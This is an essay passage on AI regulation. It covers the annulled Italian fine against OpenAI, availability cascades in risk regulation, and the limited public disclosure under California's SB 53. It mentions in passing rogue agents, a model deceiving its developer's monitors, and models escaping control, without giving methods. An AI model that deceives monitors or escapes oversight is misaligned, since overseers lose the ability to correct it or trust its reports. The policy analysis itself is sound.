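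OpenAI appealed on ten grounds, and in March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on the first ground. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU office is the lead authority for cross-border data processing. OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT, so Italy could open a case. But Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The court held that Italy should have passed the case to Ireland at that point. It did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

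ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) expects the Irish regulator to take up OpenAI's alleged violations, but *Establish, Then Escape?* doubts that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an office there. If it can't, nobody in Europe may be able to penalise OpenAI for how it launched ChatGPT, and other companies could escape a fine by opening an office before a regulator finishes its case.

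As of March 2026, no other European regulator had published a final decision on that launch period. Regulators have still influenced AI companies without fining them. Meta paused its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts for nearly a year after talks with the Irish regulator. X agreed to stop using such posts to train its chatbot Grok after the same regulator went to court. These were real changes for people who care about privacy, even though the law's only fine for the launch of generative AI was overturned, and a count of laws or penalties would miss most of them.

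### Should lawmakers follow the public's fears?

If the law can't treat every danger equally, someone has to decide which comes first. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein warn against leaving this decision to public alarm. They describe how a belief can spread because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true.

The process starts with the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. A frightening story is easy to remember, so people who hear it think the danger is more likely and repeat the story, which makes it even easier for others to remember. According to Kuran and Sunstein, this cascade continues because people learn from what others seem to believe and hide their doubts to stay socially acceptable.

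Learning from others goes wrong when people count the same evidence several times. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous, and treats each worried friend as evidence that doubles the odds. After three worried friends, the voter puts the chance at 47%. But if all three had read the same article, the voter should have doubled the odds only once, to reach 18%. If the voter then repeats the fear, a fifth person who hears it from all four counts the same article four times.

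A legislator who privately thinks a danger is exaggerated may vote for a bill to avoid seeming careless, and colleagues will take that vote as conviction, so the agreement looks stronger than it is. Activists whom Kuran and Sunstein call "availability entrepreneurs" can start a cascade deliberately by choosing which stories to publicise. Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns sometimes do good. But a law passed at the height of a cascade can outlast the fear that produced it, and money spent on it can't go to less vivid dangers. *Controlling Availability Cascades* (2012) describes harms such as inconsistent health rules and mass anxiety about foods with no confirmed hazard.

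Kuran and Sunstein propose giving civil servants more protection from public pressure and creating a scientific database that anyone can easily consult. Sunstein (2001) concludes more bluntly in *The Laws of Fear* that sensible law will follow statistical evidence and not ordinary people.

Stories about phones that secretly listen to their owners could start a cascade about surveillance, just as stories about rogue agents could start one about loss of control. The rush of statements in Congress after Coxon's resignation looks somewhat like a cascade, though public opinion looks less like one because it had barely moved in most polls. A cascade is also hard to tell from a sensible reaction to news, since well-informed people would also become more worried at about the same time after a real break-in.

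Sunstein's advice is hardest to follow when the risk is loss of control. Statistics can show how many people die from a food additive or a type of car, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and experts disagree widely. Officials shielded by law from public pressure would have to rely on their own judgement or that of people who work for AI companies.

Defenders of public influence point out that the public bears the harm. Two risks with the same expected number of deaths can differ in whether the victims agreed to take them, who profits, and whether anyone can undo the damage. Statistics can't determine how much these differences should count. The short essay *Availability cascades* describes the democratic view that if people consider death by shark worse than death in a car crash, a government may reasonably spend more to prevent each shark death.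 On this view, voters who want strict limits on face recognition may understand the odds of misuse perfectly well but refuse to live under constant observation.

Viscusi and Gayer argue that behavioural and political biases also affect government policies. Civil servants who are protected from voters can still be swayed by lobbyists, by their own vivid memories or by loyalty to a programme they designed.

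People outside the expert community may also notice a harm first. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its systems days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. Hugging Face is a technology company with skilled engineers, so this does not show that ordinary people would do as well. But a job applicant whom software keeps rejecting, or a patient whose benefits an algorithm cuts, may know that something is wrong long before a regulator has data on it. In Idaho, a lawsuit by people whose benefits had been cut this way helped persuade legislators to act on secret algorithms.

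This argument is weaker for harms that people cannot see. The ICO calls it "invisible processing" when an organisation uses people's information without their knowledge. Similarly, customers cannot observe a model deceiving its developer's monitors. A cascade is most likely to mislead in these cases, because public fear depends almost entirely on what insiders, journalists and campaigners choose to reveal.

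The strongest arguments on each side are partly about different questions. Kuran and Sunstein give good reasons to doubt that widespread alarm shows how likely a danger is, but much weaker reasons for officials to decide how bad it would be to live under surveillance, or how much risk of losing control of AI a society should accept for better medicine. Lawmakers could consult experts about the odds and voters about what they are willing to risk. These judgments are hard to separate in practice, because someone who greatly overestimates a danger will also demand too much protection from it.

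Better public information would help with that, but SB 53 provides little of it. Reports of critical incidents are exempt from California's public records law, as are companies' assessments of the risks from models they use internally. From January 2027, the state will publish an anonymised summary each year, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Attackers could learn from a detailed report how to repeat an incident, but secrecy also means that Californians who want to know whether models are escaping control will still depend mainly on leaks, lawsuits and the most dramatic cases in the news.
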